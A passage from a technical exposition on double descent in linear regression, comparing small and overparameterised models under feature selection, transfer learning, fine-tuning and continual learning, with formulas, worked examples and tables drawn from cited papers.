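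In the wave model, the boundary therefore lies at an SNR of exactly one, compared with D/(D − n − 1) in the Gaussian case, because the rows of the full wave matrix are perpendicular and equally long, so no direction amplifies the noise more than another. Small models do perform better here when the samples cover most of the D possible points. Without noise and with n = 0.9D, the best small model uses 0.6D waves and has an error of 0.6, compared with 1 for the zero predictor and 0.1 for the model that uses all the waves.

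When D equally relevant features outnumber the samples, the error falls until the model includes them all. Adding irrelevant features after that lowers the error further if D is below (n + 1)/(1 − σ/√S), the optimal size for a fully specified model. With 50 samples, S = 1, σ² = 0.25 and 70 relevant features, a model with only the relevant features has an error of 0.94. Adding 32 irrelevant features, which brings the model to its optimal size of 102, lowers the error to 0.75.

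*Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* (2022) contains a similar result, with "fake" features that are uncorrelated with the real ones. It measures error only in the weights on the real features, and in some cases that error is lowest with many fake features even though the label predictions are no better than a small model's. This measure makes the large model look somewhat better than it is, because it ignores the weights on the fake features, which add error to every prediction.

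### Choosing the strongest features first

Choosing features at random is a reasonable model for problems such as image and speech recognition, where, as Belkin and colleagues note, features are individually weak but abundant. In science and medicine, researchers usually pick features for a reason. Belkin and colleagues model perfect knowledge of which features matter with what they call "prescient" selection, which adds features in order of their true weights, strongest first. Breiman and Freedman had studied this procedure earlier.

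Choosing the strongest features first, instead of at random, reverses the result, and the best small model now beats the best large one. In this example, D = 100, n = 40, S = 1 and σ² = 0.04 as before, and the squared weight of feature j is proportional to 1/j², so the strongest feature carries 61 per cent of the signal. By the paper's formula, the best small model has 14 features and an error of 0.08, while the best large model has 53 features and an error of 0.40. Using all 100 features gives an error of 0.63, the same as under random selection, because the order doesn't matter when every feature is included.

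A simple test determines where a small model should stop. Adding a feature with squared true weight b to a model that has p features lowers the expected error only if

b > (M + σ²)/(n − p − 1)

where M is the missing signal before the addition. The numerator is the variance that the current model leaves unexplained, and the denominator is roughly the number of spare samples. In the example the fourteenth feature has a squared weight of 0.0031 and only just passes, while the fifteenth, at 0.0027, fails. In the problem with 500 equal features, each squared weight is 0.002 and the first feature would need 0.020. No ordering could help there, because no feature is stronger than another.

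The test also shows when dropping features helps a small model that has too many for its sample size. The model with 45 features, 50 samples and σ = 0.3 had an error of 1.01. If the 45 features are equally strong, dropping 25 of them leaves the error at 1.00, so the large model is still better, with an error of 0.52. If ten of the 45 carry the whole signal and the modeller knows which ten, keeping only those gives an error of 0.02.

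In practice, an expert's choice of features falls somewhere between random and perfect. In the problem with 500 features, 50 samples and no noise, suppose the weights are unequal and an expert picks ten features that carry a share f of the signal. The small model's error is 1.26(1 − f) times the zero predictor's. It beats the zero predictor if f exceeds 20 per cent, and it beats the model with all 500 features if f exceeds 28 per cent. Ten random features would carry 2 per cent on average, so the expert must do about fourteen times better than chance to beat the full model. This is easy if a few features dominate, but no one can do it if hundreds matter equally.

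Hastie and colleagues study the middle ground with a formula in which the omitted share of the signal shrinks steadily as the model grows:

M/S = (1 + p/n)^(−a)

The early features capture more when the exponent a is larger. For an SNR of 5, their limiting error formula gives these best models, with errors as shares of S.

| Exponent a | Signal still missing at p = n | Best small model: p/n | Error | Best large model: p/n | Error |
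|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 5.3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.34 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 0.70 |

At this noise level, the large model wins until a reaches just below 3, and the small model wins after that. The large model wins if a model with as many features as samples would still miss more than about 14 per cent of the signal. Hastie and colleagues prove a simpler sufficient condition: the overall minimum lies beyond the threshold whenever SNR is above 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 here. The table shows that this condition is conservative, since the large model also wins at higher values of a. Its wins are narrow, with errors of 0.92 against 1.00 and 0.82 against 0.92, whereas the small model wins by a wide margin at a = 5.

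Missing signal also changes the shape of the large model's error curve. When the feature set is incomplete, adding features beyond the threshold can at first reduce both the noise term and the signal loss, because the new features capture signal that previously acted as noise. Once few useful features are left to add, the usual loss of signal takes over, and the error rises again towards S if the SNR is above 1. If the SNR is 1 or less, the large model is worse than the zero predictor at every size, no matter how fast the missing signal shrinks.

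The order in which features enter can thus determine whether the second descent goes lower than the first. According to *Double Descent* (2024), seeing the effect requires "some dross among the sequence of models". Its simulated example fits a series of polynomial models, adding all the linear terms, then the squares, cubes, quartics and quintics. The true function has quartic terms, which enter only after the model has more features than samples. The error falls again at that point because the model finally includes the right features. Adding the quartic terms earlier would have left less reason to use more features than samples.

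Choosing strong features does not remove the peak at the threshold, because the weak ones left out still act as noise. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) observed this in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, using weekly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1989 to 2023. They reconstructed each map, with 44,219 locations, from the readings of at most 200 sensors. Each map is a weighted sum of fixed spatial patterns, of which they kept the 100 strongest. The patterns correspond to features and the sensors to samples.

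When weaker patterns or measurement noise contaminated the readings, the error without regularisation spiked near 100 sensors, and earlier in some set-ups. The spike appeared both with random sensor positions and with positions that an algorithm chose as informative. When Klishin and colleagues removed the weaker patterns from the data and used noise-free readings, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. They identify the field's common practice of matching the number of sensors to the number of patterns as the worst possible choice.

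## Training on one task and testing on another

So far the training and test data have shared one set of true weights, but under model shift their true weights differ. The model is trained on a source task with true weights w_s and tested on a target task with true weights w_t. S is now the squared length of w_t, δ² is the squared distance between w_s and w_t, and the model error is the squared distance between the fitted weights and w_t. Both tasks use the features of the Gaussian test bed.

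If the two weight vectors have the same length and form an angle θ, the divergence is 2S(1 − cos θ). Two unrelated tasks have vectors at right angles and a divergence of 2S. At 60 degrees the divergence equals S, and beyond that angle the source data can only harm a large model.

### Using the source model unchanged

A small model fitted to n source samples has weights ŵ = w_s + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. Its distance from the target's weights has a fixed part, w_s − w_t, and a noise part that averages zero. The squared lengths therefore add on average, and the expected error is

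δ² + pσ²/(n − p − 1)

The small model recovers the source task faithfully, so it carries the whole divergence over to the target.

For a large model the fitted weights are Πw_s plus noise, where Π projects onto the subspace spanned by the n training feature vectors. The part of the error that does not come from noise is

Πw_s − w_t = Π(w_s − w_t) − (I − Π)w_t

The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Since Π keeps n/p of a vector's squared length on average, the expected error, with the noise term unchanged, is

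(1 − n/p)S + (n/p)δ² + nσ²/(p − n − 1)

Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, derive both expressions, divided by the number of features, for tasks whose true weights are random. They also allow the source weights to be a known rotation of the target weights plus random differences, and the rotation doesn't affect the result.

Divergence between the two tasks adds its full value to the small model's error, but only n/p of its value to the large model's. With 50 samples and 100 features, a divergence of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the small model's error and 0.35 to the large model's. Divergence affects the large model less because that model learns less about the source task, so it also learns correspondingly less of what the two tasks have in common.

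Subtracting δ² from both errors shows how the two effects combine. The small model is left with pσ²/(n − p − 1), its error when nothing shifts. The large model is left with

(1 − n/p)(S − δ²) + nσ²/(p − n − 1)

which is its no-shift error with S replaced by S − δ². The comparison between the two models is therefore the one from the previous section at a lower signal strength. S − δ² can be called the usable signal. Divergence favours the large model in the same way as a weaker signal does, and with the same drawback, since a large model tends to win when there is little to be learned.

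The table shows this for 50 source samples, S = 1 and σ = 0.5. The small model has 30 features, and the large model has the best number of features for each divergence, (n + 1)/(1 − σ/√(S − δ²)).

| Divergence δ² | Usable signal | Small model's error | Best large size | Best large model's error | Zero predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.395 | 102 | 0.755 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.895 | 174 | 0.958 | 1 |
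| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.095 | 585 | 0.998 | 1 |

At a divergence of 0.5, the small model still has the lower error. The two models have equal errors of 0.98 at a divergence of about 0.585. At 0.7 the large model has the lower error, but it needs 585 features, and its error is only 0.002 below that of predicting zero every time. Once the divergence reaches 0.75, the usable signal is no larger than the noise variance, and no large model beats the zero predictor. So the large model is the best of the three only between 0.585 and 0.75, where its error is at most 0.02 below the zero predictor's.

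There is no such window when the small model has fewer features. With 10 features, its noise term is 0.064, and it beats the zero predictor until the divergence reaches 0.936, well past the point where every large model stops doing so. More generally, the no-shift rule implies that for large n, a large model can beat both the zero predictor and the small model at some divergence only if the small model has more than half as many features as samples.

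When the divergence exceeds S, the usable signal is negative. The large model's error is a weighted average of S and δ², with weights 1 − n/p and n/p, plus a noise term. If δ² is at least S, so is the average, and the noise term raises the error further, so the zero predictor beats every large model. Adding features still reduces the error, because it moves weight from δ² to S and shrinks the noise term, but the error only approaches S from above.

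The protection comes from shrinkage, and a small model can be shrunk without adding features. If the two true weight vectors are equally long, halving all the weights of the 30-feature model lowers its expected error at a divergence of 0.7 from 1.095 to 0.70, far below the large model's 0.998. Halving them also helps at the other two divergences, where the errors fall to 0.35 and 0.60. The right factor depends on quantities that the modeller has to estimate, and choosing it well is a form of tuned regularisation, which a later section covers.

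Features missing from the fitted model can add to both sources of error. Dar and colleagues extend their model so that the target depends on such features. The missing features act as label noise, as they do without a shift, and can also act as extra divergence, because the source weights partly reflect them. Both effects shrink as the model includes more features. In the paper's example, the missing share of the signal falls as (1 + p/n)^(−2.5), and the lowest errors can then occur in the overparameterised range.

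### Fine-tuning on a few target samples

Often a small amount of target data is also available. Fine-tuning runs gradient descent on these data, starting from the source model's weights instead of from zero, until the model fits the target samples as well as it can. The number of target samples is n₀, and the noise level in their labels is σ₀².

If the model has fewer features (p) than target examples (n₀), least squares on the target data has a single solution, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The source weights therefore have no effect on the error, which is pσ₀²/(n₀ − p − 1).

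If the model has more than n₀ features, gradient descent changes the weights only within the n₀ directions that the target samples' feature vectors span. In the other p − n₀ directions, the weights keep their values from source training. Gradient descent converges to the exact fit to the target data that is closest to the source weights. Kim, Kim and Park study this estimator in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) and write it as the min-norm interpolator of the target data plus the part of the source weights perpendicular to all the target feature vectors.

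The error follows from a formula already derived. Subtract the source model's predictions from the target labels, and fine-tuning becomes an ordinary min-norm fit to what is left. The true weights of this leftover task are w_t minus the source model's weights, and their expected squared length is the error of the source model used unchanged. Call that error E. The large-model formula with E in place of S gives

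(1 − n₀/p)E + n₀σ₀²/(p − n₀ − 1)

A model that sees only target data starts from zero weights, and for it E is simply S. When the model is also large for the source data, substituting the expression for E gives the exact error of Kim and colleagues:

(1 − n₀/p)·[(1 − n/p)S + (n/p)δ² + nσ²/(p − n − 1)] + n₀σ₀²/(p − n₀ − 1)

One example has 50 source samples, 12 target samples, S = 1, a divergence of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.25 on both tasks. Ten features are enough to include all the relevant ones.

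| Features | Source data only | Target data only | Source data, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

After fine-tuning, the model with 100 features has less than a third of the error of the model with ten. This is the most favourable comparison for overparameterisation in the example, because fitting ten weights to twelve noisy samples puts the small model next to its interpolation threshold. Before fine-tuning, the small model had an error of 0.26, which is a third of the fine-tuned large model's error.

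The large model's advantage also disappears quickly as target data accumulate. With 15 target samples, the fine-tuned ten-feature model has an error of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the 100-feature model. With 21, the ten-feature model's error falls to 0.25, and fine-tuning it becomes better than leaving the source weights unchanged.

The model with 30 features has fewer features than the 50 source samples but more than the 12 target samples. Source training loses none of the signal, and fine-tuning leaves 60 per cent of the remaining error and adds some noise. Its final error is 0.53, lower than that of both fine-tuned neighbours in the table. Whether a model is overparameterised can thus depend on which of its two training sets is considered, so some models, like this one, do not fit either side of a comparison between small and large models.

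Fine-tuning improves on the unchanged source model only if the source model's error is large enough compared with the target noise:

E > σ₀²·p/(p − n₀ − 1)

This is the condition for a min-norm fit to beat the zero predictor, applied to the leftover task. The 100-feature model easily meets it, with an error of 0.86, well above the threshold of 0.29. A model with 25 features has a source error of 0.46, below its threshold of 0.52, and gets slightly worse when fine-tuned.

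### When source data help a large model

Source training always adds noise to a large model, since the source labels are noisy and the model fits them exactly. It helps only if the weights it supplies are closer to w_t than zero weights are. Kim and colleagues prove that the fine-tuned model has a lower expected error than the target-only interpolator exactly when

(S − δ²)/σ² > p/(p − n − 1)

The left side is the usable signal divided by the source noise level. The same inequality determines whether a large source model, used unchanged, beats the zero predictor on the target task. The target data only scale the gain, by the factor 1 − n₀/p, and don't affect whether the inequality holds. In the example, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 2.04, so the source data help, lowering the error by 0.13.

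Dar and colleagues reach the same boundary through a different comparison. They penalise the distance between the new weights and the source weights and tune the strength of the penalty, rather than fitting the target data exactly. When the source model has more parameters than source examples, they show that this method beats tuned ridge regression on the target data alone if the inequality above holds. For a small source model, the condition becomes δ² + pσ²/(n − p − 1) < S. In both cases, the source model is worth using if it beats the zero predictor on the target task without any changes to its weights.

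A source model near its own interpolation threshold fails the condition. With 60 features in the running example, the right side of the inequality is 6.7, and fine-tuning from the source gives an error of 1.44, compared with 0.86 from target data alone. The source data don't help until there are at least 75 features. The peak in the source model's error thus reappears on the target task, far from the target data's own threshold. Dar and colleagues show this with 64 target and 128 source samples, where their transfer method removes the peak at 64 features and creates one at 128.

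More source data can therefore do harm, since with p fixed each additional sample moves n towards the threshold. Within the overparameterised range, Kim and colleagues find that the gain is greatest at

n = p − 1 − √(p(p − 1)σ²/(S − δ²))

The formula applies only when the usable signal exceeds σ² by at least a small margin. With the example's 100 features, the optimum is 43 source samples, so discarding seven of the 50 at random would lower the error from 0.787 to 0.781. That reduction is trivial, but with 90 source samples the large model would do much worse than with no source samples.

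The optimum applies only while n is below p. Once source samples outnumber features, the model stops losing signal in source training, and its noise falls again. In the example, 140 source samples are enough to give a lower error than the optimal 43, and with 500 the fine-tuned error falls to 0.27. Someone with plenty of source data should use all of it and choose the number of features to suit the sample size.

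Kim and colleagues' simulations agree closely with the formulas. Kim and colleagues used S = 10, a noise variance of 1, 50 target samples and a divergence equal to 40 per cent of S, and averaged the error over 50 runs.

| Features | Target data only | Fine-tuned from 50 source samples | Fine-tuned from the optimal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.51 | 7.79 | 6.72 |
| 1,000 | 9.56 | 9.31 | 7.61 |

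The formula gives an optimum of 176 source samples for 300 features and 590 for 1,000. Without source data, the error rises towards the zero predictor's error of 10 as features are added. Transfer slows that rise but does not reverse it in any of the three columns. Even the lowest error, 6.72, leaves two thirds of the signal unrecovered, with 226 samples in total and noise at a tenth of the signal strength.

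Kim and colleagues also simulated features with unequal variances, where a large model's error can keep falling as it grows. They used 25 target samples and three possible sources of 75 samples each, with divergences of 0, 30 and 60 per cent of the squared length of w_t. With 300 features, the error was 11.6 using target data alone and 7.5, 9.2 and 10.0 after fine-tuning from the three sources. With 1,000 features, it was 3.9 using target data alone and 3.2, 3.8 and 4.3 after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues describe fine-tuning as better than the target-only interpolator even at 60 per cent divergence, but in their averages its error at that divergence is higher with 700 and 1,000 features. A larger model has less to gain from a poor source because its target-only error is already lower.

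None of these conditions can be checked directly, because δ² and S are unknown. Kim and colleagues propose a test that splits the target data into five parts, fine-tunes on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. A source passes if its average error exceeds that of the target-only interpolator by no more than half the standard deviation of the target-only error across the five parts. The test filtered out a harmful source in their simulations, but they leave open whether it reliably picks the right sources. With a dozen target samples, each part would hold two or three, and the result would be close to a guess.

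Fine-tuning towards the source weights also assumes that the two tasks' weights match feature by feature. Dar and colleagues give an example in which each source weight blurs a target weight with its neighbours. Although the modeller knows the blur and allows for it, fine-tuning helps only in a certain range of overparameterised sizes, and the benefit fades in larger models. The best linear combination of the source weights and the target data does considerably better in those larger models. The source weights of a very large model are heavily shrunk and contaminated, so a method that treats them as plain estimates of the true weights makes poor use of them.

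### Shared and task-specific features

Many pairs of tasks share only some of their features. House prices in two cities may both depend on floor area and age, while distance to the beach matters in one and distance to the ski lift in the other. Ju and colleagues model this with a set of shared features and a separate set for each task. The source model has k shared features and p₁ source-specific ones. After training it, the modeller keeps the k shared weights for the target task and discards the rest. The target model combines the shared features with p₂ target-specific ones.

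The modeller then has two options. Copying freezes the shared weights and trains only the target-specific ones, much as engineers reuse the early layers of an image-recognition network. Fine-tuning starts from the shared weights, sets the target-specific ones to zero, and trains them all. Let T be the expected squared distance between the carried-over weights and the target's true shared weights, and let Q be the squared length of the true target-specific weights. For a large target model, copying has the expected error

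T + n₀(T + σ₀²)/(p₂ − n₀ − 1) + (1 − n₀/p₂)Q

and fine-tuning has

(1 − n₀/(k + p₂))(T + Q) + n₀σ₀²/(k + p₂ − n₀ − 1)

Under copying, mistakes in the frozen weights act exactly like extra noise in the target labels. The target-specific weights then fit that noise, so T is multiplied by a factor greater than one. Under fine-tuning, the target data correct some of these mistakes, so the factor is less than one. But fine-tuning loses more of Q, because the shared weights fit some of the signal that the target-specific weights should fit.

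With 50 target samples, 20 shared and 70 target-specific features, σ₀ = 0.2 and Q = 1, a perfect source gives an error of 0.39 for copying and 0.50 for fine-tuning. Copying has the lower error only while T is below about 0.03. At T = 0.3, its error is 1.48, compared with 0.63 for fine-tuning. In simulations by Ju and colleagues, copying also did slightly better at about 70 target-specific features when both tasks had little noise and the target-specific signal was strong.

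For a small target model the choice matters more. Fine-tuning discards the source and has the error (k + p₂)σ₀²/(n₀ − k − p₂ − 1), which is 0.18 with 20 shared and 20 target-specific features. Copying fits only 20 weights to the target data and has the error

T + p₂(T + σ₀²)/(n₀ − p₂ − 1)

which is 0.03 for a perfect source and stays below 0.18 until T reaches 0.09. Freezing the shared weights thus gives a small model the protection that a large one gets from its spare directions. Both small models beat the 70-feature ones here, since the noise is low and they lose none of Q.

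Ju and colleagues also find that the usual comparison of signal with noise determines how the error changes as target-specific features are added beyond the threshold. If the signal is larger than the noise, the error falls and then rises; otherwise it keeps falling. For copying, the signal is Q and the noise is T + σ₀², while for fine-tuning, the signal is T + Q and the noise is σ₀². A poor source therefore tends to make the copying error fall throughout and the fine-tuning error fall and then rise, and both effects appear in the simulations.

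A curve that falls throughout does not necessarily mean that overparameterisation helps, though Ju and colleagues describe such cases as benign overfitting. Both formulas tend to T + Q as the model grows. This limit is the error of a model that carries over the shared weights, sets the target-specific weights to zero and uses no target data. When the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the error approaches the limit from above, so an overparameterised model of any finite size does worse than one that uses no target data.

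In their results on the source model, if the total number of features is fixed, T increases with the number treated as shared, so it is best to carry over only the weights of the truly shared features. This is partly because the noise in the carried-over weights reaches the target, while the noise in the source-specific weights does not. A source model with 200 features, 100 samples and σ² = 1 has a total noise term of 1.01. Of this, 0.505 reaches the target if 100 features are treated as shared, and 0.025 if only five are.

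Adding shared features to a fixed number of source-specific ones changes both the total noise and the proportion carried over to the target. With k shared features, p₁ source-specific features and n samples, the noise that reaches the target grows while k² is below p₁(p₁ − n − 1) and shrinks afterwards. With 200 source-specific features and 100 samples, it grows until there are about 141 shared features. Adding shared features dilutes the noise, but it also means transferring more noisy weights, and at first the second effect is larger.

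A large source model can also spread part of the source-specific signal over the shared weights. Ju and colleagues prove upper bounds that limit this effect by the smaller of r and 1 − r, where r is the unfitted share of the source model. Just above the threshold, the source data determine nearly every weight, so little signal spreads. When features vastly outnumber samples, the model retains too little signal for the spread to matter. In the simulations, making the source-specific weight vector five times as long changed the error only in the middle of the overparameterised range.

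Leaving out a truly relevant feature sometimes helps. Ju and colleagues give an example with two shared features, one of which has a weight of 0.1 on the source task and zero on the target. Dropping that feature from the shared set and adding a redundant source-specific feature in its place raises the source noise level by only 0.01 and halves the number of noisy weights carried over to the target. They use their bounds to prove that this lowers T if the source noise is strong enough.

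However, the noise has to be very strong. With 100 source samples and 110 features, the bounds require σ² above about 9.9, although the signal strength is at most 1. Whenever the bounds prove the advantage, the noise in the one remaining weight contributes more than 1 to T, so carrying over nothing would be even better.

Small source models offer a more useful version of the idea. There T is a sum over the shared features, and each one contributes the squared difference between its two true weights plus a noise variance of σ²/(n − k − p₁ − 1). Leaving a weight at zero costs its squared target value instead. If the target model gets no further training, a weight is worth carrying over only if

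(target weight)² − (difference between the two weights)² > σ²/(n − k − p₁ − 1)

This is the usable-signal rule applied to one feature at a time. With 50 source samples, 30 features and σ² = 0.25, the right side is 0.013. A feature with the same weight on both tasks satisfies the rule if that weight exceeds 0.115 in absolute value. A feature whose weight is more than twice as large on the source task as on the target never satisfies it, however little noise there is.

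## Learning several tasks: in sequence, pooled or averaged

When one model has to serve several tasks, the natural measure is its average error over all of them, so a model that fits one task closely is penalised for its errors on the others. The training data may arrive one task at a time, be pooled, or stay with separate owners who share only their fitted weights. The comparison between small and large models has a different result in each case.

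### Training on one task after another

*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) derives exact errors for the sequential case in the Gaussian test bed. There are T tasks, each with n samples and noise level σ². The model starts from zero weights and trains on each task in turn until gradient descent converges, keeping its weights between tasks and never returning to earlier data. For a large model, training on each task is the fine-tuning step of the previous section.

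Let Dᵢ be the average squared distance from task i's true weights to the true weights of all T tasks, counting the zero distance to itself. After the last task, the small model's expected average error is

D_T + pσ²/(n − p − 1)

As in fine-tuning, the last task erases all the earlier ones. The large model's error is

r^T·S + Σᵢ (1 − r)·r^(T−i)·Dᵢ + σ²(1 − r^T)·p/(p − n − 1)

where S is the average signal strength of the tasks and the sum runs over all of them.

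The first two parts form a weighted average, because the weights r^T and (1 − r)r^(T−i) add up to one. S is the zero predictor's error, and Dᵢ is the error of a model with exactly the true coefficients of task i. With 50 samples per task, 500 features and eight tasks, the zero predictor has a weight of 43 per cent, the last task 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and the first task just under 5 per cent. A large model thus retains a little of every task, unlike a small model, which retains only the last.

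Lin and colleagues conclude that a large model is more likely to beat a small one when noise is high and the tasks are dissimilar, because the small model's error rises with both, whereas the corresponding terms of the large model's error vanish as p grows. They support this with simulations of eight tasks, each with 50 samples, ten relevant features and a signal strength of 1. The tasks share the same true weights in one set of runs and have mutually perpendicular true weights in the other. The simulated errors, averaged over 300 runs, match the formulas. The second descent is deepest when the tasks are perpendicular and the noise is at its highest level.

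A deep descent means only that the error falls far below its peak. The table gives the errors calculated from the formulas with σ = 1.

| p | Model | Eight identical tasks | Eight perpendicular tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | small | 0.26 | 2.01 |
| 100 | large | 2.04 | 3.78 |
| 500 | large | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| 2,000 | large | 1.005 | 1.33 |
| 5,000 | large | 1.001 | 1.14 |
| any | zero predictor | 1 | 1 |

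For perpendicular tasks, the large model starts to beat the ten-feature model at about 540 features. But both do worse than always predicting zero, and the large model improves only by moving closer to the zero predictor.

### When dissimilar tasks favour the large model

With two tasks, D₁ and D₂ both equal half the task divergence δ². Leaving out the noise terms and subtracting the small model's error from the large model's gives

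r²·(S₁ + S₂ − δ²)/2 = r²·(w₁·w₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two signal strengths and w₁·w₂ is the inner product of the true weight vectors. If the tasks pull in similar directions, the inner product is positive and the large model loses on this part of the error. If the tasks are perpendicular, the two models tie. Only conflicting tasks, whose weight vectors point more than 90 degrees apart, help the large model here. Suppose the second task is the exact opposite of the first, with S = 1 for both. The small model then has an error of 2 before noise, and a large model with r = 0.5 has an error of 1.75, but the zero predictor's error is 1.

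The calculation extends to T tasks of equal length with the same angle between every pair. Write c for the cosine of that angle. Every Dᵢ then equals 2S(1 − c)(T − 1)/T, which can be called D, and the large model's error before noise is r^T·S + (1 − r^T)·D. This is below the small model's error, D, only if D exceeds S, which requires

c < (T − 2)/(2(T − 1))

The threshold is 0 for two tasks, 1/4 for three and 3/7 for eight, and it approaches 1/2 as T grows. In degrees, tasks must be at least 90 degrees apart when there are two, about 65 when there are eight and 60 when there are very many. With more tasks, the large model therefore needs less disagreement between them to beat the small one on this part of the error. Whenever it does, however, D is greater than S, so even without noise the large model's error is greater than the zero predictor's and less than the small model's.

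Adding the noise gives the large model's full error in the equal-angle case:

r^T·S + (1 − r^T)·[D + σ²p/(p − n − 1)]

It beats the zero predictor only if the bracket is below S, or

S − D > σ²·p/(p − n − 1)

This is the transfer condition from the previous section, with usable signal equal to S − D. The number of features needed depends on T only through D. The bracket is always greater than D + σ². A small model with at most (n − 1)/2 features has an error of at most D + σ², so it beats every large model that beats the zero predictor. For sequences also, then, a large model can be the best of the three only if the small model has more than about half as many features as samples.

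High noise on its own favours the large model over a given small one, because extra features dilute the noise. But the noise to be diluted comes from all T tasks, so there is T times as much of it. To match the noise term of a ten-feature model after eight tasks of 50 samples, a large model needs about 1,430 features, and at that size the zero predictor already has a weight of 75 per cent.

The large model's useful wins come with similar tasks. If the eight tasks are identical and σ = 0.3, the best large model has about 130 features and an error of 0.17, compared with 0.52 for the best large model trained on a single task. Repetition helps it because each new batch of samples fills in directions that the earlier ones missed. A 40-feature model refits from scratch on every task and stays at 0.40. (A ten-feature model has an error of 0.02, so the large model wins only if the modeller cannot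 narrow the features down.)

### An atypical last task

The large model depends less on the last task, an advantage that doesn't appear in the equal-angle case. Suppose seven tasks are identical and one is perpendicular to them, with S = 1 and σ = 0.3.

| Position of the odd task | Small model, 10 features | Large model, 500 features | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.77 | 0.78 | 1 |
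| First | 0.27 | 0.70 | 1 |

When the odd task comes last, the small model fits it well but fails on the other seven, and the large model is the best of the three. Shrinking the small model's weights would not fix this, because they retain nothing from the majority tasks. When the odd task comes first, the small model forgets it and fits the majority well. If the odd task is equally likely to fall in any of the eight positions, the small model's average error is 0.46, which is lower than the large model's error when the odd task comes first or last. The large model therefore protects against the odd task coming last, but its error is considerably higher on average.

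When the order of tasks can be chosen, the most typical task should come last. Lin and colleagues prove that, for large models and tasks of equal signal strength, the average error is lowest when the tasks come in decreasing order of their total distance from the others.

Learning in sequence has another weakness when there are many tasks. With identical tasks and a fixed number of features, the weight on the zero predictor shrinks to zero as T grows, but the noise term rises towards σ²p/(p − n − 1), which is more than σ². This happens because the model fits the fresh noise in every task. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, recover the formula of Lin and colleagues as a special case and point out that this floor on the error remains however many tasks there are. They remove it by penalising the squared change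 in the weights from one task to the next. For tasks drawn at random around a common mean, the best fixed penalty grows roughly as T/ln T, and in the limit of many tasks and a strong penalty the weights converge to the mean.

Stopping gradient descent early has almost the same effect as the penalty and takes less computation. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, show that with a fixed number of steps per task, the best step size shrinks roughly as (ln T)/T. Their proof covers any fixed ratio of samples to features, so a small model that stops early also retains some information from earlier tasks, whereas one trained to convergence forgets them completely.

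### Forgetting

Researchers who study sequential training usually also report forgetting. Lin and colleagues define it as the error on an old task at the end of the sequence minus the error just after the model trained on that task, averaged over all tasks but the last. A small model's forgetting is the average squared distance between the last task's true weights and those of the earlier tasks. A large model's forgetting goes to zero as the number of features grows, which they attribute to a larger memory.

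The formulas suggest that the larger model forgets less because it learns less. In the example of eight perpendicular tasks with σ = 1, the ten-feature model has an error of 0.26 on a task just after training on it and 2.26 at the end, so its forgetting is 2. With 2,000 features, the error averages 1.14 just after training and 1.33 at the end, so forgetting is only 0.18. But an error of 1.14 is worse than the zero predictor's, so the larger model has learned nothing useful about the task and has little to forget.

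The definition implies an exact relation between forgetting F and the average final error G:

F = [T·G − (sum over all tasks of the error just after training)]/(T − 1)

A change that doesn't affect the average final error, G, can reduce forgetting only by making the model worse at tasks it has just trained on. Lin and colleagues give an example, though they don't describe it this way. They prove that, with four or six tasks split equally between two kinds, strictly alternating between the kinds minimises forgetting. Task order doesn't affect G in this case, so alternation reduces forgetting only by raising the errors just after training.

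The same relation explains a result that Lin and colleagues call surprising. When the first two of four tasks share no features with the last two, making the first two less similar to each other can reduce forgetting. The dissimilarity makes the model worse at the second task from the start, so it has less performance to lose. The coefficient that produces this effect is proportional to r² + r − 1, which is negative only if r is below 0.62, meaning there are fewer than about 2.6 times as many features as samples. Above that ratio, dissimilar tasks increase forgetting.

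The best order for the tasks can also depend on the goal. If one task differs from all the others, forgetting is lowest when that task comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence, but the average final error is lowest when it comes first.

Forgetting can also be negative, meaning that later tasks improve the model on earlier ones. For two identical tasks, this happens to a large model exactly when S/σ² exceeds p/(p − n − 1), which is also the condition for beating the zero predictor. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves that when there is no noise, a single weight vector fits every task, and the tasks arrive in random order, forgetting after k tasks is at most a constant divided by k. This bound is for forgetting on the training data, where each task's error is zero just after training.

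Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, describe a setting in which a large model learns one task well and retains it after learning a second. The labels depend on d hidden variables. The model's features are p noisy mixtures of these variables, so every added feature carries some signal. The second task has the same labels, but a random rotation scrambles its features, much as a common neural network benchmark scrambles image pixels.

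Goldfarb and Hand bound the large model's test error on the first task, as a share of the zero predictor's. With high probability it is at most

72√(d/n) + 18n/p after the first task

72√(d/n) + 96√(n/p) after the second

Both bounds fall as features are added, so the model does not drift back to the zero predictor. In high dimensions the rotated weights are almost perpendicular to the original ones, and training on the second task barely disturbs what the model learned from the first. A small model trained to convergence on the second task would end up with the rotated weights. Its error on the first task would then be about the same as the zero predictor's, so the large model does clearly better here.

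The constants are very loose, though. The second bound falls below the zero predictor's error only if n is more than 5,184 times d and p is more than 9,216 times n. With ten hidden variables, that requires more than 50,000 samples and 470 million features. The theorem therefore establishes how the error scales, but it is not very informative about models of ordinary size.

### Pooling the data of all tasks

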